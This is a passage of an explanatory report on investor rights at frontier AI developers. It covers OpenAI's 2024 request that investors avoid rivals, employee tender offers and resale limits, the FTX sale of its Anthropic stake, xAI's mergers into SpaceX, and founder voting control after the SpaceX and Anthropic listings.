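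### OpenAI's request about five rivals

The best-documented private term at a frontier developer restricted investors. In October 2024, while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion, it asked investors not to fund five companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). They were:

- Anthropic;
- xAI;
- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started after leaving;
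- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine;
- Glean, which makes search software for businesses.

OpenAI asked investors to avoid funding its rivals, but the request was not legally binding, according to Windows Central's *As OpenAI begs for billions it asks investors to avoid Elon Musk's* and The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024). The Windows Central article quotes a source who told the Financial Times that OpenAI's message was, in effect, that an investor would get shares but "can't commit to our competitors".

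Exclusivity requests were once unremarkable. Clark writes in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that venture investors used to routinely avoid backing a company's direct rivals, but had increasingly begun to hedge by investing in competing AI companies. Mascarenhas compares the newer approach to buying an index fund in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, and cites Sequoia Capital, which had joined a $6 billion round at xAI. Sequoia later co-led Anthropic's Series H.

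OpenAI had apparently considered the idea much earlier. In a message that came out in the Musk litigation, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, and that only a few companies ever could. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reproduces the message. Altman was discussing a serving director who had co-founded the AI company Inflection. That description fits Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023, so Altman probably wrote the message at least a year and a half before the October 2024 round.

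### Altman's account in court

Musk and xAI asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop OpenAI from making or enforcing any agreement that barred its investors from funding rivals, which they said was an illegal boycott. Altman denied under oath that investors in OpenAI had to give up investing in rivals. He said OpenAI had told only those investors due to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that it would have to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. The court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes his statement at length.

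OpenAI's lawyers defended a preference for investors who did not back rivals. They argued that experienced investors help a young company more when they can see sensitive information, and that an investor closely involved with a competitor could misuse that information.

The judge refused the injunction in March 2025. xAI relied mainly on three news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay and gave little weight, and it produced no statement from any investor. xAI's finance chief said one of OpenAI's investors had declined to fund xAI because of the request, but xAI submitted that evidence too late for the judge to consider, and the judge thought it would not have changed the result. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors, which made it hard to show serious harm.

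The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and took no position on what had happened, so the ruling does not confirm Altman's version. Altman's statement was sworn, but as a defendant he had a strong interest in describing the request as mild. The earlier message makes it more believable that OpenAI sought informal promises, but it does not contradict his sworn statement, which denied only that such a promise was a condition of investing.

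The two versions may also have felt similar to an investor. A fund with hundreds of millions of dollars in a private company would not want to lose access to information about the business, so a warning about losing that access could discourage it from backing Anthropic almost as much as a ban would.

Altman understood the restriction to be industry standard, but the NVCA's 2025 form only partly supports that. The form lets a company stop sending reports to a competitor, but a financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20 percent of every rival and has no right to choose a rival's director. It also lets venture funds invest in competing companies, provided they keep each company's information confidential. OpenAI's rule was close to the standard one if "non-passive" meant having a board seat at a rival, but it went much further if the term covered leading a rival's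 funding round.

### Investors who backed OpenAI's rivals anyway

At least four of the nine investors that S&P Global (2024) names in OpenAI's October 2024 round later invested in Anthropic. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Microsoft and Nvidia took part, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Altimeter co-led the $65 billion Series H in May, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), which represented all four lead investors.

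Whatever OpenAI asked for did not keep these investors away from Anthropic for long. Their choices do not show what the terms were, because they may have lost access to OpenAI's confidential information by investing in Anthropic, they may never have had it, or OpenAI may have stopped enforcing the restriction. Microsoft is a special case because it had its own contracts with OpenAI and its own engineers inside the company.

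### Terms that work against investors

OpenAI's restriction shows how a company can use information rights, which are usually described as protection for investors, to influence what investors do elsewhere. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so an investor without regular accounts has to guess what its stake is worth. The threat of losing those accounts therefore gives the company some leverage even over a very large fund.

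Delaware law normally lets a shareholder inspect a company's records for a proper purpose and go to court if the company refuses. Investors who sign the NVCA's standard form waive that right until the company lists. Larger investors keep a contractual right to inspect, but a smaller investor can get little more than a count of the company's shares.

This waiver could matter at a public benefit corporation, where shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. To build a case, they need evidence of how the directors made the decision. Shareholders who have signed the waiver cannot use the usual legal route to obtain board papers before suing, and their contractual right to information lets the company withhold confidential material.

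The confidentiality clause in the same form allows an investor to use what it learns only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. An investor that learned of a worrying safety result could raise it with management or, if the transfer rules allowed, sell its shares. It could not ordinarily publish the result, although the clause permits disclosure that the law requires.

Foreign investors sometimes sign side letters that remove rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes for national security risks, and a board observer or access to unpublished technical information can be enough to bring a minority investment under its jurisdiction. The NVCA notes that the parties often address this with a letter stating that the foreign investor will not get an observer, regardless of the terms in the other documents. Singapore's GIC, Abu Dhabi's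 MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have all invested in frontier developers. It is not publicly known whether any of them signed such a letter.

### What remains hidden

When it listed, Anthropic disclosed much more about its agreements with suppliers than about any side letters with funds. The exhibits Rijo catalogued include no separate side letter with a venture or sovereign fund. Anthropic may have had none, or it may have had letters it did not need to file, because US rules require companies to publish only material contracts and investors' information rights commonly end at a listing.

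The public does not know which OpenAI investors received continuing access in 2024, what counted as a non-passive investment, whether OpenAI ever ended anyone's access, or whether later investors accepted similar terms. Even less is known about xAI, and no xAI side letter has become public.

The secrecy of side letters affects people inside these companies as well as outside. An investor without an equal-treatment clause may not know that another investor has a veto over a sale. Employees deciding whether to take part of their pay in shares cannot tell whose consent a future deal would need. Unless Anthropic showed its letters to the trustees who choose most of its directors, the trustees might appoint a director to pursue a policy that an investor had a contractual right to block.

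A dispute might not make the terms public. The NVCA's form offers arbitration as an alternative to court and notes that it may be more confidential. Altman's explanation of the 2024 request came out in a public lawsuit brought by a rival.

Listed and unlisted developers also differ in what they disclose about their largest contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) uses Anthropic's stock market filings to class $441.7 billion of its computing contracts as non-cancelable. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's $730.4 billion.

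## Secondary sales and limits on resale

An investor who cannot change how a company is run may prefer to sell. In a private company, this means a secondary sale, in which a holder sells existing shares and the company receives no new money. OpenAI requires its own consent to any such sale, and Anthropic did the same until it listed.

### One sale, step by step

Most start-ups require board approval before anyone sells common stock, and many add a right of first refusal, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). That right lets the company buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The NVCA's model documents also give investors a co-sale right, which lets them sell shares alongside a founder who is selling.

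Suppose a co-founder with 600,000 shares agrees to sell 100,000 of them to an outside fund at $50 each:

1. The founder tells the company who the buyer is, how many shares are for sale and at what price.
2. The company uses its right of first refusal on 40,000 shares and pays $2 million. The investors may buy the other 60,000 at the same price, but none does.
3. An investor with 400,000 shares uses its co-sale right. The two sellers divide the remaining 60,000 in proportion to their holdings, so the founder sells 36,000 and the investor 24,000.
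4. The board approves the fund as a shareholder, and the company records the transfer.

The founder sells 76,000 shares for $3.8 million, and the fund gets 60,000 shares instead of 100,000. The board could also have stopped the sale at no cost to the company by refusing its consent.

A right of first refusal can deter buyers even when the company never uses it, because a fund may spend weeks valuing the shares only for the company to buy them at the fund's price.

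Under Delaware law, as Axios explains, a resale restriction that a company imposes after someone has bought shares binds that person only if they accept it. Restrictions on preferred stock are less common at young companies than at those worth more than $10 billion. An early investor may therefore be freer to sell than one who put in far more money later.

In May 2026 Anthropic declined to tell Axios whether it restricted sales of preferred stock. By October, Anthropic (2026) stated publicly that its bylaws restricted transfers of both preferred and common stock, and that any transfer without the board's approval was void. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect most of the board, so the directors it elected could in principle have decided who became a shareholder, though boards often delegate routine approvals.

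OpenAI's rule is at least as broad. OpenAI (2025) requires the company's written consent for direct and indirect transfers and counts a pledge as a transfer, so an employee also needs consent to borrow against OpenAI shares.

### The main tender offers

Staff at both companies have mostly sold through tender offers, in which the company sets the price, finds the buyers and decides who may sell and how much. Holders then choose whether to accept.

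| Sale | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyers | Who could sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | About $27 billion | Not reported | Investors | Some staff |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | $1.5 billion | SoftBank | About 400 current and former staff |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and others | Current and former staff with two years' service |
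| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Below the $5–6 billion that investors wanted | Outside investors | Current and former staff with one year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI itself | Current and former staff |

In the earliest of these sales, staff sold "profit units", or rights to OpenAI's future profits, because the company was still a capped-profit partnership, Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. By late 2024 SoftBank was paying $210 a share, according to Goldman (2024). SoftBank later bought another $1 billion of staff shares in a separate deal at a $300 billion valuation, a few months before the sale at $500 billion.

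OpenAI had authorised staff to sell up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but they sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). OpenAI limited each person to $30 million. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, reports that more than 600 people took part and about 75 reached the limit. Those 75 would account for roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total sold. Some of them might have sold more if OpenAI had let them, so the shortfall may not reflect confidence in the company.

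Anthropic arranged an employee share sale alongside its February 2026 funding round, at the same $350 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that outside investors were to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares. The sale closed in April, when other investors were already making offers that valued the company at $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026).

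Anyone who sold in the tender therefore received less than half of what other investors would apparently have paid, and the buyers Anthropic had admitted got the benefit. Staff could decline to sell, and many seem to have done so, but they had no right to sell to a higher bidder.

OpenAI changed the method in August 2026 by buying the shares itself, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a summary of US press reports by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The price matched the March funding round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Three months later, new investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more.

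A buyback brings in no new shareholder and slightly raises everyone else's percentage. It also spends the company's cash, which in OpenAI's case had come largely from investors. Protective provisions on buybacks commonly exempt some purchases from staff, and it is not public whether OpenAI's investors had to approve this one.

### How FTX's stake changed hands

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and had to sell it after going bankrupt the following year. In early 2024 it still held 7.84 percent of the company, according to court documents cited in *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds to acquire FTX's $1 bln stake*, a Reuters report published by Dunya News.

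FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was gathering money to repay customers, asked the court for permission to sell its Anthropic shares in portions and at different times. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* reports that the estate wanted to time its sales to follow Anthropic's fundraising. The judge agreed in February.

FTX's Anthropic shares were non-voting class B stock, and its bankruptcy estate based their price on Anthropic's latest valuation of $18.4 billion (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*). The bankruptcy put a block of nearly 8 percent on the market, but this was much less dangerous for Anthropic's leaders than a sale of voting shares because no buyer could use the block to elect a director.

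Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei could challenge prospective buyers of FTX's stake in the company, although they took no part in the sale talks, according to PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, which summarises a CNBC report. They told the bankers that they ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds but would not object to Mubadala, a sovereign fund of the United Arab Emirates.

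This right let the Amodeis object to particular buyers, and they are not known to have tried to stop the whole sale. That might have been difficult, because bankruptcy judges sometimes decline to enforce restrictions that would keep an estate from selling its property.

In Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), dated 22 March, the seller was a company formerly called Alameda Research Ventures, part of the trading business linked to FTX. The first group of buyers paid about $884 million, and a Mubadala company bought the largest block. The FTX estate later sold its last 15 million shares at $30 each, for about $452 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist. G Squared, a venture fund, bought 4.5 million of them, and more than a dozen other funds and investment firms bought the rest.

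FTX's bankruptcy estate received roughly $1.3 billion for its Anthropic shares, close to the value implied by Anthropic's last funding round. The seller's bankruptcy and the very large size of the block did not noticeably lower the price, largely because demand was so strong.

### What the buyer of an SPV interest owns

Investors whom an AI company would not accept as shareholders often try to buy through a special purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV holds the shares, or is supposed to, and the investor buys an interest in the SPV. The investor has no vote at the AI company and no right to see its accounts. If something goes wrong, the investor's claim is against the SPV or whoever sold the interest.

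Some SPVs are legitimate. The newsletter OnlyCFO points out that many single-layer SPVs work well for companies and investors. Problems usually arise when one SPV buys into another, because each layer charges fees and adds a contract that could fail.

Suppose two stacked SPVs each take 5 percent at the start and 20 percent of their investors' gains. Someone puts $100,000 into the outer one:

| Step | Amount |
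| --- | --- |
| Left to buy shares after both entry fees | $90,250 |
| Value of those shares if the price doubles | $180,500 |
| After the inner SPV takes its part of the gain | $163,400 |
| After the outer SPV takes its part of the gain | $150,720 |

Although the shares have doubled, the investor has made about 51 percent. That calculation also assumes that the shares exist. Garfinkle (May 2026) described people willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to a broker without checking whether the shares were real.

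In a July 2025 notice, OpenAI warned that unapproved sales of its equity, including through SPVs, "forward" contracts and digital tokens that represent shares, may "carry no economic value" for the buyer and may invalidate the underlying equity. An employee who sells this way therefore risks losing the shares. Anthropic went further in its own warning and banned SPVs from acquiring its stock in past or future funding rounds. OnlyCFO notes that even a legitimate shareholder would have needed board approval to move shares into an SPV.

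Forward contracts are the hardest to stop because nothing changes in the company's records. An employee takes the buyer's money now, keeps the shares, and promises to deliver them, or their value, after the company goes public. The buyer depends entirely on the employee's honesty and solvency, possibly for several years, and would find it awkward to sue over a deal that the company regards as void.

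In May 2026 Anthropic named eight trading platforms as unauthorised, including Forge and Hiive. According to Quartz (2026), both replied that they handle only company-approved transfers, and Forge added a warning to its Anthropic listing. By October Anthropic's list named only one firm, but Anthropic warned that removal from the list did not amount to approval.

Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the ban, because a legal fight with many small holders could have delayed its listing. Some SPVs that claimed to hold Anthropic stock had filed papers with the US securities regulator. SpaceX, by contrast, reportedly had many SPVs among its shareholders and did not seem to mind. The warnings therefore probably deterred new buyers more than they removed existing holders.

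### Why selling puts little pressure on the leadership

Shareholders in a public company who lose confidence in it can sell their shares to anyone. If enough of them sell, the share price falls. Executives who own shares lose wealth, the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and someone may buy enough cheap stock to replace the board.

A company that controls resale can largely prevent investors from moving its valuation by selling their shares. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI did not let investors sell in its October 2025 tender. The August 2026 buyback was also for staff. In both 2026 tenders, the price came from a funding round the company had already negotiated. Several investors could therefore have wanted to sell without any change in the official valuation.

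An investor can still sell privately if the company approves. But the company has a strong incentive to approve a buyer who likes its current direction, so when a critic sells, the leadership may end up with friendlier shareholders.

Investors have more power when they refuse to buy. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars depends on selling its next round, and a failed round would humiliate it publicly. But the threat is weak unless many investors join in. In late April 2026, Garfinkle reports, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers. If one fund had refused, another could have taken its place.

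### How a pending sale binds staff

A tender lets employees turn shares into cash they can spend, for example on a house. Fortune describes such sales as an important way to keep talented people without listing the company, and Smalera, writing for a firm that trades private shares, treats them as a form of pay. Service requirements give employees a further reason to stay. In October 2025, someone who had worked at OpenAI for 20 months could not sell any shares.

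A pending secondary sale gives staff a reason to support the leader who can complete it. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, staff risked losing a sale in which Thrive Capital would buy their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. OpenAI completed the sale after Altman returned. The staff's financial motive can't be separated from their other reasons for supporting him, but no investor had to use a contract right to win that support.

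A company that controls who can take part in a share sale can use that power over former employees. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to strip departing employees of vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The papers also let OpenAI exclude former staff from tenders, which would have left them with shares they could not sell. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public in May 2024, and later tenders included former employees.

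A company's hold on its employees weakens once they have sold shares. A researcher who has just sold $30 million of stock can afford to resign over a safety dispute or start a competitor. The limit on each person's sales partly offsets this, because employees who reach it usually have much more stock left and want the price to keep rising.

### The case for regular sales

Tenders can also let a developer delay a listing. Without them, staff with valuable shares and no cash would press for one, and some would face tax bills on stock they could not sell. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, made a similar point about OpenAI, whose employees had held fully vested shares for some time (金融界). MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* says private sales let employees realise the value of their shares "without the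 demands of an IPO". It took the August buyback as a possible sign that a listing was not imminent, which proved right.

A company under less pressure to go public has less reason to rush out products to impress stock market investors. Its leaders can hold back a model for more testing without thousands of employees watching a daily share price.

But this relief mainly reaches staff. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion and included the view that tenders are "just a release valve for liquidity". Venture funds that cannot take part still need another way to sell. Tenders also do not pay for compute, and OpenAI's buyback used $7 billion that could have gone towards it. Regular staff sales cannot replace the tens of billions of dollars that a listing can raise.

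## What happens to investor rights in a merger or a stock market listing

Investors who cannot freely resell their shares usually exit their investment when the company merges with another or lists on a stock exchange. Both events end most of the rights they negotiated. A merger replaces their shares, on terms a controlling shareholder may have set. A listing usually turns preferred stock into common stock and ends vetoes and voting agreements. xAI's investors went through two mergers and a listing in less than 15 months.

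### How a merger replaces shares

Once the boards agree on a merger and enough shareholders approve it, every share of the absorbed company converts into shares or cash at the agreed rate, including the shares of people who voted against the deal. The old charter stops protecting them, so a veto over mergers is useful only before the deal closes.

Venture voting agreements often contain a "drag-along" clause, which requires shareholders to support a sale that certain groups have approved and to waive appraisal, the right to have a court value their shares and to receive that amount in cash. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such a waiver against experienced investors who had lawyers.

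The exchange rate needs most scrutiny when one person controls both companies. Suppose company A is worth $200 billion and company B $1,000 billion, and the same person owns 50 percent of A and 40 percent of B. At those values, A's shareholders should get a sixth of the combined company. If the controller values A at $250 billion instead, they get a fifth of it, or $240 billion:

| Group | Gain or loss from the higher valuation |
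| --- | --- |
| Controller, as a shareholder of A | +$20 billion |
| Controller, as a shareholder of B | −$16 billion |
| A's other shareholders | +$20 billion |
| B's other shareholders | −$24 billion |

The controller gains only $4 billion overall because it owns similar stakes in both companies, so it has less reason to set an unfair rate. But a controller may have other reasons to favour one side, such as rescuing a company that is short of cash.

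### xAI's two mergers

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in exchange for shares. Musk announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X, after subtracting X's debt. An investor who had owned 1 percent of xAI before the deal now owned about 0.71 percent of a combined company that included X.

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, including X. Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares, with xAI shares valued at about $75.46 and SpaceX shares at about $526.59. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Ignoring dilution from funding rounds between the two mergers, an investor who held 1 percent of xAI before the first merger would have ended with about 0.14 percent of SpaceX.

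Musk was on both sides of each deal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes him as a stockholder, director and officer of both xAI and X before the mergers. It also treats both deals as transactions between companies "under common control", a term US accounting rules generally reserve for companies in which the same person or group holds more than half of the votes.

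Nevada law requires a company's board and the holders of a majority of its votes to approve a merger of this kind. Musk could therefore give shareholder approval at xAI without any outside investor's vote, unless xAI's charter gave the preferred holders a separate vote. It is not publicly known whether they had such a vote or used it. An xAI investor told Reuters in March 2025 that Musk had not asked investors to approve the deal with X. No committee of independent directors is publicly known to have reviewed either merger.

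The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' legal liability, points out that because SpaceX and xAI were both private, Musk could set their relative values, close the deal and then inform investors. It quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who says a merger of two public companies controlled by Musk would ordinarily have required steps such as an independent committee, outside opinions on the price and a shareholder vote, and would probably have led to a lawsuit.

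### What a dissenting xAI investor could do

The most direct remedy was appraisal, the right to demand the fair value of one's shares in cash. Nevada law generally gives this right to shareholders who were entitled to vote on a merger and did not vote for it. A court setting the fair value may not discount it because the holding is small or hard to sell. The right would not have helped an investor who had waived it in a drag-along clause.

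Seeking appraisal was also risky. An investor with 1 million xAI shares received SpaceX stock worth about $75.5 million at the merger price. Appraisal would have produced $90 million if a court had valued xAI at $90 a share, but only $60 million if it had valued xAI at $60. The investor would also have paid legal costs, waited a long time, and given up any later rise in SpaceX's value. At SpaceX's June listing price, the stock from the merger was worth about $96.7 million.

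A lawsuit over Musk's conduct would have been harder to win in Nevada than in Delaware. Delaware courts often require a controller with a conflict of interest to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Nevada law, as The D&O Diary explains, starts with a presumption in directors' favour and generally holds them liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law. A controlling shareholder's main duty there is to avoid pressuring directors to breach their duties in a way that gives the controller a special benefit. Nevada, Texas and Delaware compete for incorporations, and in 2025 all three changed their laws in ways that make it harder to sue controllers.

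Investors can lose even under Delaware's stricter test. Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016, when Musk was the largest shareholder of both. Tesla shareholders sued, but the Court of Chancery found after a trial that the price had been fair, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

Redemption rights, which let investors make a company buy back their shares, probably didn't help xAI's investors either. No such right is publicly known, but the NVCA's model charter treats a merger like this one as a sale. Preferred holders can then claim their original investment if that exceeds what their shares would receive in the merger. This protection would have been worth little because the merger valued xAI at $250 billion, more than any of its funding rounds had.

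The merger left xAI's commercial contracts in place. Valor Equity Partners, an xAI shareholder, also leased chips to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements with payments totaling about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees those payments, so Valor has a larger company's backing as a lessor, even though it may have lost special rights as an xAI shareholder.

Some of xAI's lenders also benefited from the listing. Fortune (2026) reported beforehand that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the money it would raise. These commitments included repaying loans from Valor, X Corp and xAI investors, and buying radio spectrum from EchoStar.

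### How Tesla's $2 billion became SpaceX stock

In January 2026 Tesla, Musk's car company, agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI preferred stock. The merger turned its right to that stock into SpaceX common stock. By May, Tesla held 18,990,195 Class A shares of SpaceX, and this number fits the merger terms almost exactly:

1. At $75.46 a share, $2 billion buys about 26.5 million xAI shares.
2. At 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of those, Tesla receives about 3.8 million SpaceX shares.
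3. SpaceX split each share into five in May 2026, which makes about 18.99 million.

Tesla therefore received $2 billion of SpaceX stock at the merger prices. It gave up preferred stock, which had priority over common shareholders, for common stock amounting to about 0.15 percent of SpaceX. The shares were worth about $2.56 billion at the listing price, so the exchange turned out well. But Tesla had chosen to invest in an AI company, and within weeks it was a shareholder in a rocket company. Musk was chief executive of Tesla and owned about 20 percent of it, so Tesla's other shareholders depended on someone with an interest in all three companies.

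### What a listing ends

Public investors expect to buy the same kind of share as everyone else, and banks are reluctant to sell stock in a company where earlier investors keep vetoes. The NVCA's model charter therefore converts all preferred stock into common stock automatically when the company lists at or above a set price and raises at least a set amount. A specified majority of preferred holders can also vote to convert all the preferred stock, so a single fund usually cannot block the conversion.

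When preferred shares convert to common stock, their holders lose their priority for payment in a sale, their protective provisions, their right as a class to elect a director, and their protection against new shares sold at a lower price. The voting agreement normally ends too, as do investors' rights to receive reports and to buy part of each new funding round.

Registration rights, which let investors make the company complete the paperwork for selling their shares to the public, often survive a listing. At SpaceX, a 2020 agreement gives these rights to Musk's entities, Google, Valor and the fund DFJ Growth, among others. Six months after the listing, holders of a majority of the shares that carry these rights can demand a registration worth more than $250 million. Musk owns about half of those shares, so the other investors might struggle to reach a majority without him.

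Investors also have to wait before they can sell. Many SpaceX shareholders agreed to a 180-day "lock-up", though they can sell parts of their holdings earlier, in stages. Others agreed to restrictions that last until SpaceX reports its results for the quarter ending in June 2027. Musk agreed to hold all his shares for 366 days.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

xAI's former investors now own shares in a company that Musk controls even more securely. SpaceX has three classes of common stock:

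| Class | Votes per share | Special rights | Main holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | None | Public shareholders, Valor, Tesla |
| B | 10 | Elects 51 percent of directors, rounded up; votes separately on certain mergers and on changes to its own rights | Musk, with about 93 percent |
| C | 0 | None | None in issue |

On a board of eight, Class B shareholders elect five directors. All voting shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk has enough votes to choose those too. SpaceX can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive only with a majority of the Class B votes, so it cannot remove him without his consent.

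Early reports, such as The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), put Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes. The June filing estimates his share of the votes after the listing at 82.4 percent, or 82.3 percent if the underwriters, the banks selling the stock, used their full option to buy more. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed the price and number of shares behind that estimate, and the underwriters used their option in full, so 82.3 percent is the better figure. The filing also gives a figure of 84.4 percent, which includes 350 million shares that Musk had options to buy.

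Musk owns about 46 percent of SpaceX's equity, or about 40 percent excluding roughly 1.3 billion Class B shares that he will keep only if the company meets performance and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all SpaceX's votes. If he lost them, he would still have about 78 percent of the remaining votes.

### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic also gave its founders control of the general shareholder vote when it listed, but they cannot choose most of the board. The co-founders' company, the Founder LLC, holds the only Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the vote to elect every director whom the LTBT does not choose. Holders of Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, split the other 49.9 percent.

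| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTBT | 4 | 4 |
| Common stockholders | 2 | None separately |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | None separately |
| General vote, with a founder majority | None | 3 |

The founders can therefore fill three of the seven seats, including the one that preferred investors used to fill. The LTBT elects the other four, though Zinner notes that one of these requires additional approval. Under Delaware law, a sale of Anthropic would ordinarily need approval from both the board and the shareholders.

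New share sales cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. According to Lichtenberg, if the founders disagree, their whole block goes to the side that most of them back. If neither side has a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders then split 60 to 40 over a candidate, the overall result is also 60 to 40, so public shareholders have effectively decided it.

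The founders also own Class A shares, so their combined vote is well above 50.1 percent when they agree. If they owned 15 percent of the Class A stock, for instance, they would have about 57.6 percent of the vote. They could give away nearly all of their Class A shares and keep control.

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. If only three co-founders remained, the share would still exist, and two of them could apparently direct 50.1 percent of the vote. After the share disappears, Class A holders would elect the three directors, while the LTBT would still elect most of the board.

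Amazon, Google and other business partners still hold non-voting Class N stock. Seven chip and cloud companies bought more of it alongside the offering, in a private sale worth about $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Class N stock generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to ordinary funds, those funds could vote the shares. This would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but would not affect the Class F block.

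### What Anthropic's preferred investors gave up

Anthropic's voting preferred holders gave up their one director and the anti-dilution protection tied to that director's approval. They also lost their priority in a sale and their class votes on changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's stock. After the listing, a fund that converted into 5 percent of the Class A stock had about 2.5 percent of the general vote and no director of its own.

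The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, including the election of directors. This now applies to early venture funds as well as to small retail investors.

The priority was worth most to the latest investors and almost nothing to those who had bought in at a small fraction of the listing price. Investors in the May 2026 round paid $65 billion for about 6.7 percent of Anthropic. If another company had later bought Anthropic for $700 billion, they would have recovered their $65 billion with the priority, but received only about $47 billion with common stock.

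There is no public account of why the preferred holders agreed, but they had several plausible reasons. They gained a public market for their stock, which opened with an offering at $83 a share. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the offering, but being able to sell later without the board's permission was valuable to funds that eventually have to return money to their own investors.

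The investors also had little control left to lose. The LTBT already chose most of the board, and the investors' one director could not block a decision alone. Some investors may have welcomed more power for the founders as a check on the trustees, since the founders own a large amount of stock and the trustees own none. The founders and staff together can now override the LTBT.

Investors also had little reason to fear that extra founder votes would depress the share price. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on US technology listings since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because the most promising companies can most easily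 persuade investors to accept it.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that their economic stake alone would have given them only a limited voice. An investor who disliked the plan could have opposed the charter change, but would probably have failed if enough other holders supported it. Blocking the change could also have delayed a listing that would have made the investor's own shares easier to sell.

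### Private and public rights compared

A listing takes away negotiated power and gives every shareholder some legal protection. The usual differences are these:

| Right | Investor in private preferred stock | Public shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority in a sale | Can usually recover the original investment first | None over other common holders |
| Choosing directors | Sometimes one seat for the class | A share of the general vote, which founders control at Anthropic and SpaceX |
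| Vetoes | Often over sales, new shares and debt | None by contract; votes on mergers, most charter changes and some large share issues |
| Protection from dilution | Often price protection and a right to join new rounds | None |
| Information | Confidential reports, usually only for larger holders | Audited annual accounts, quarterly reports and prompt notice of major events, for everyone |
| Selling | Often needs the company's consent | Free on the exchange, once any lock-up ends |
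| Suing over false statements | Usually has to prove fraud or a broken contract | Can often sue over a false prospectus without proving intent |
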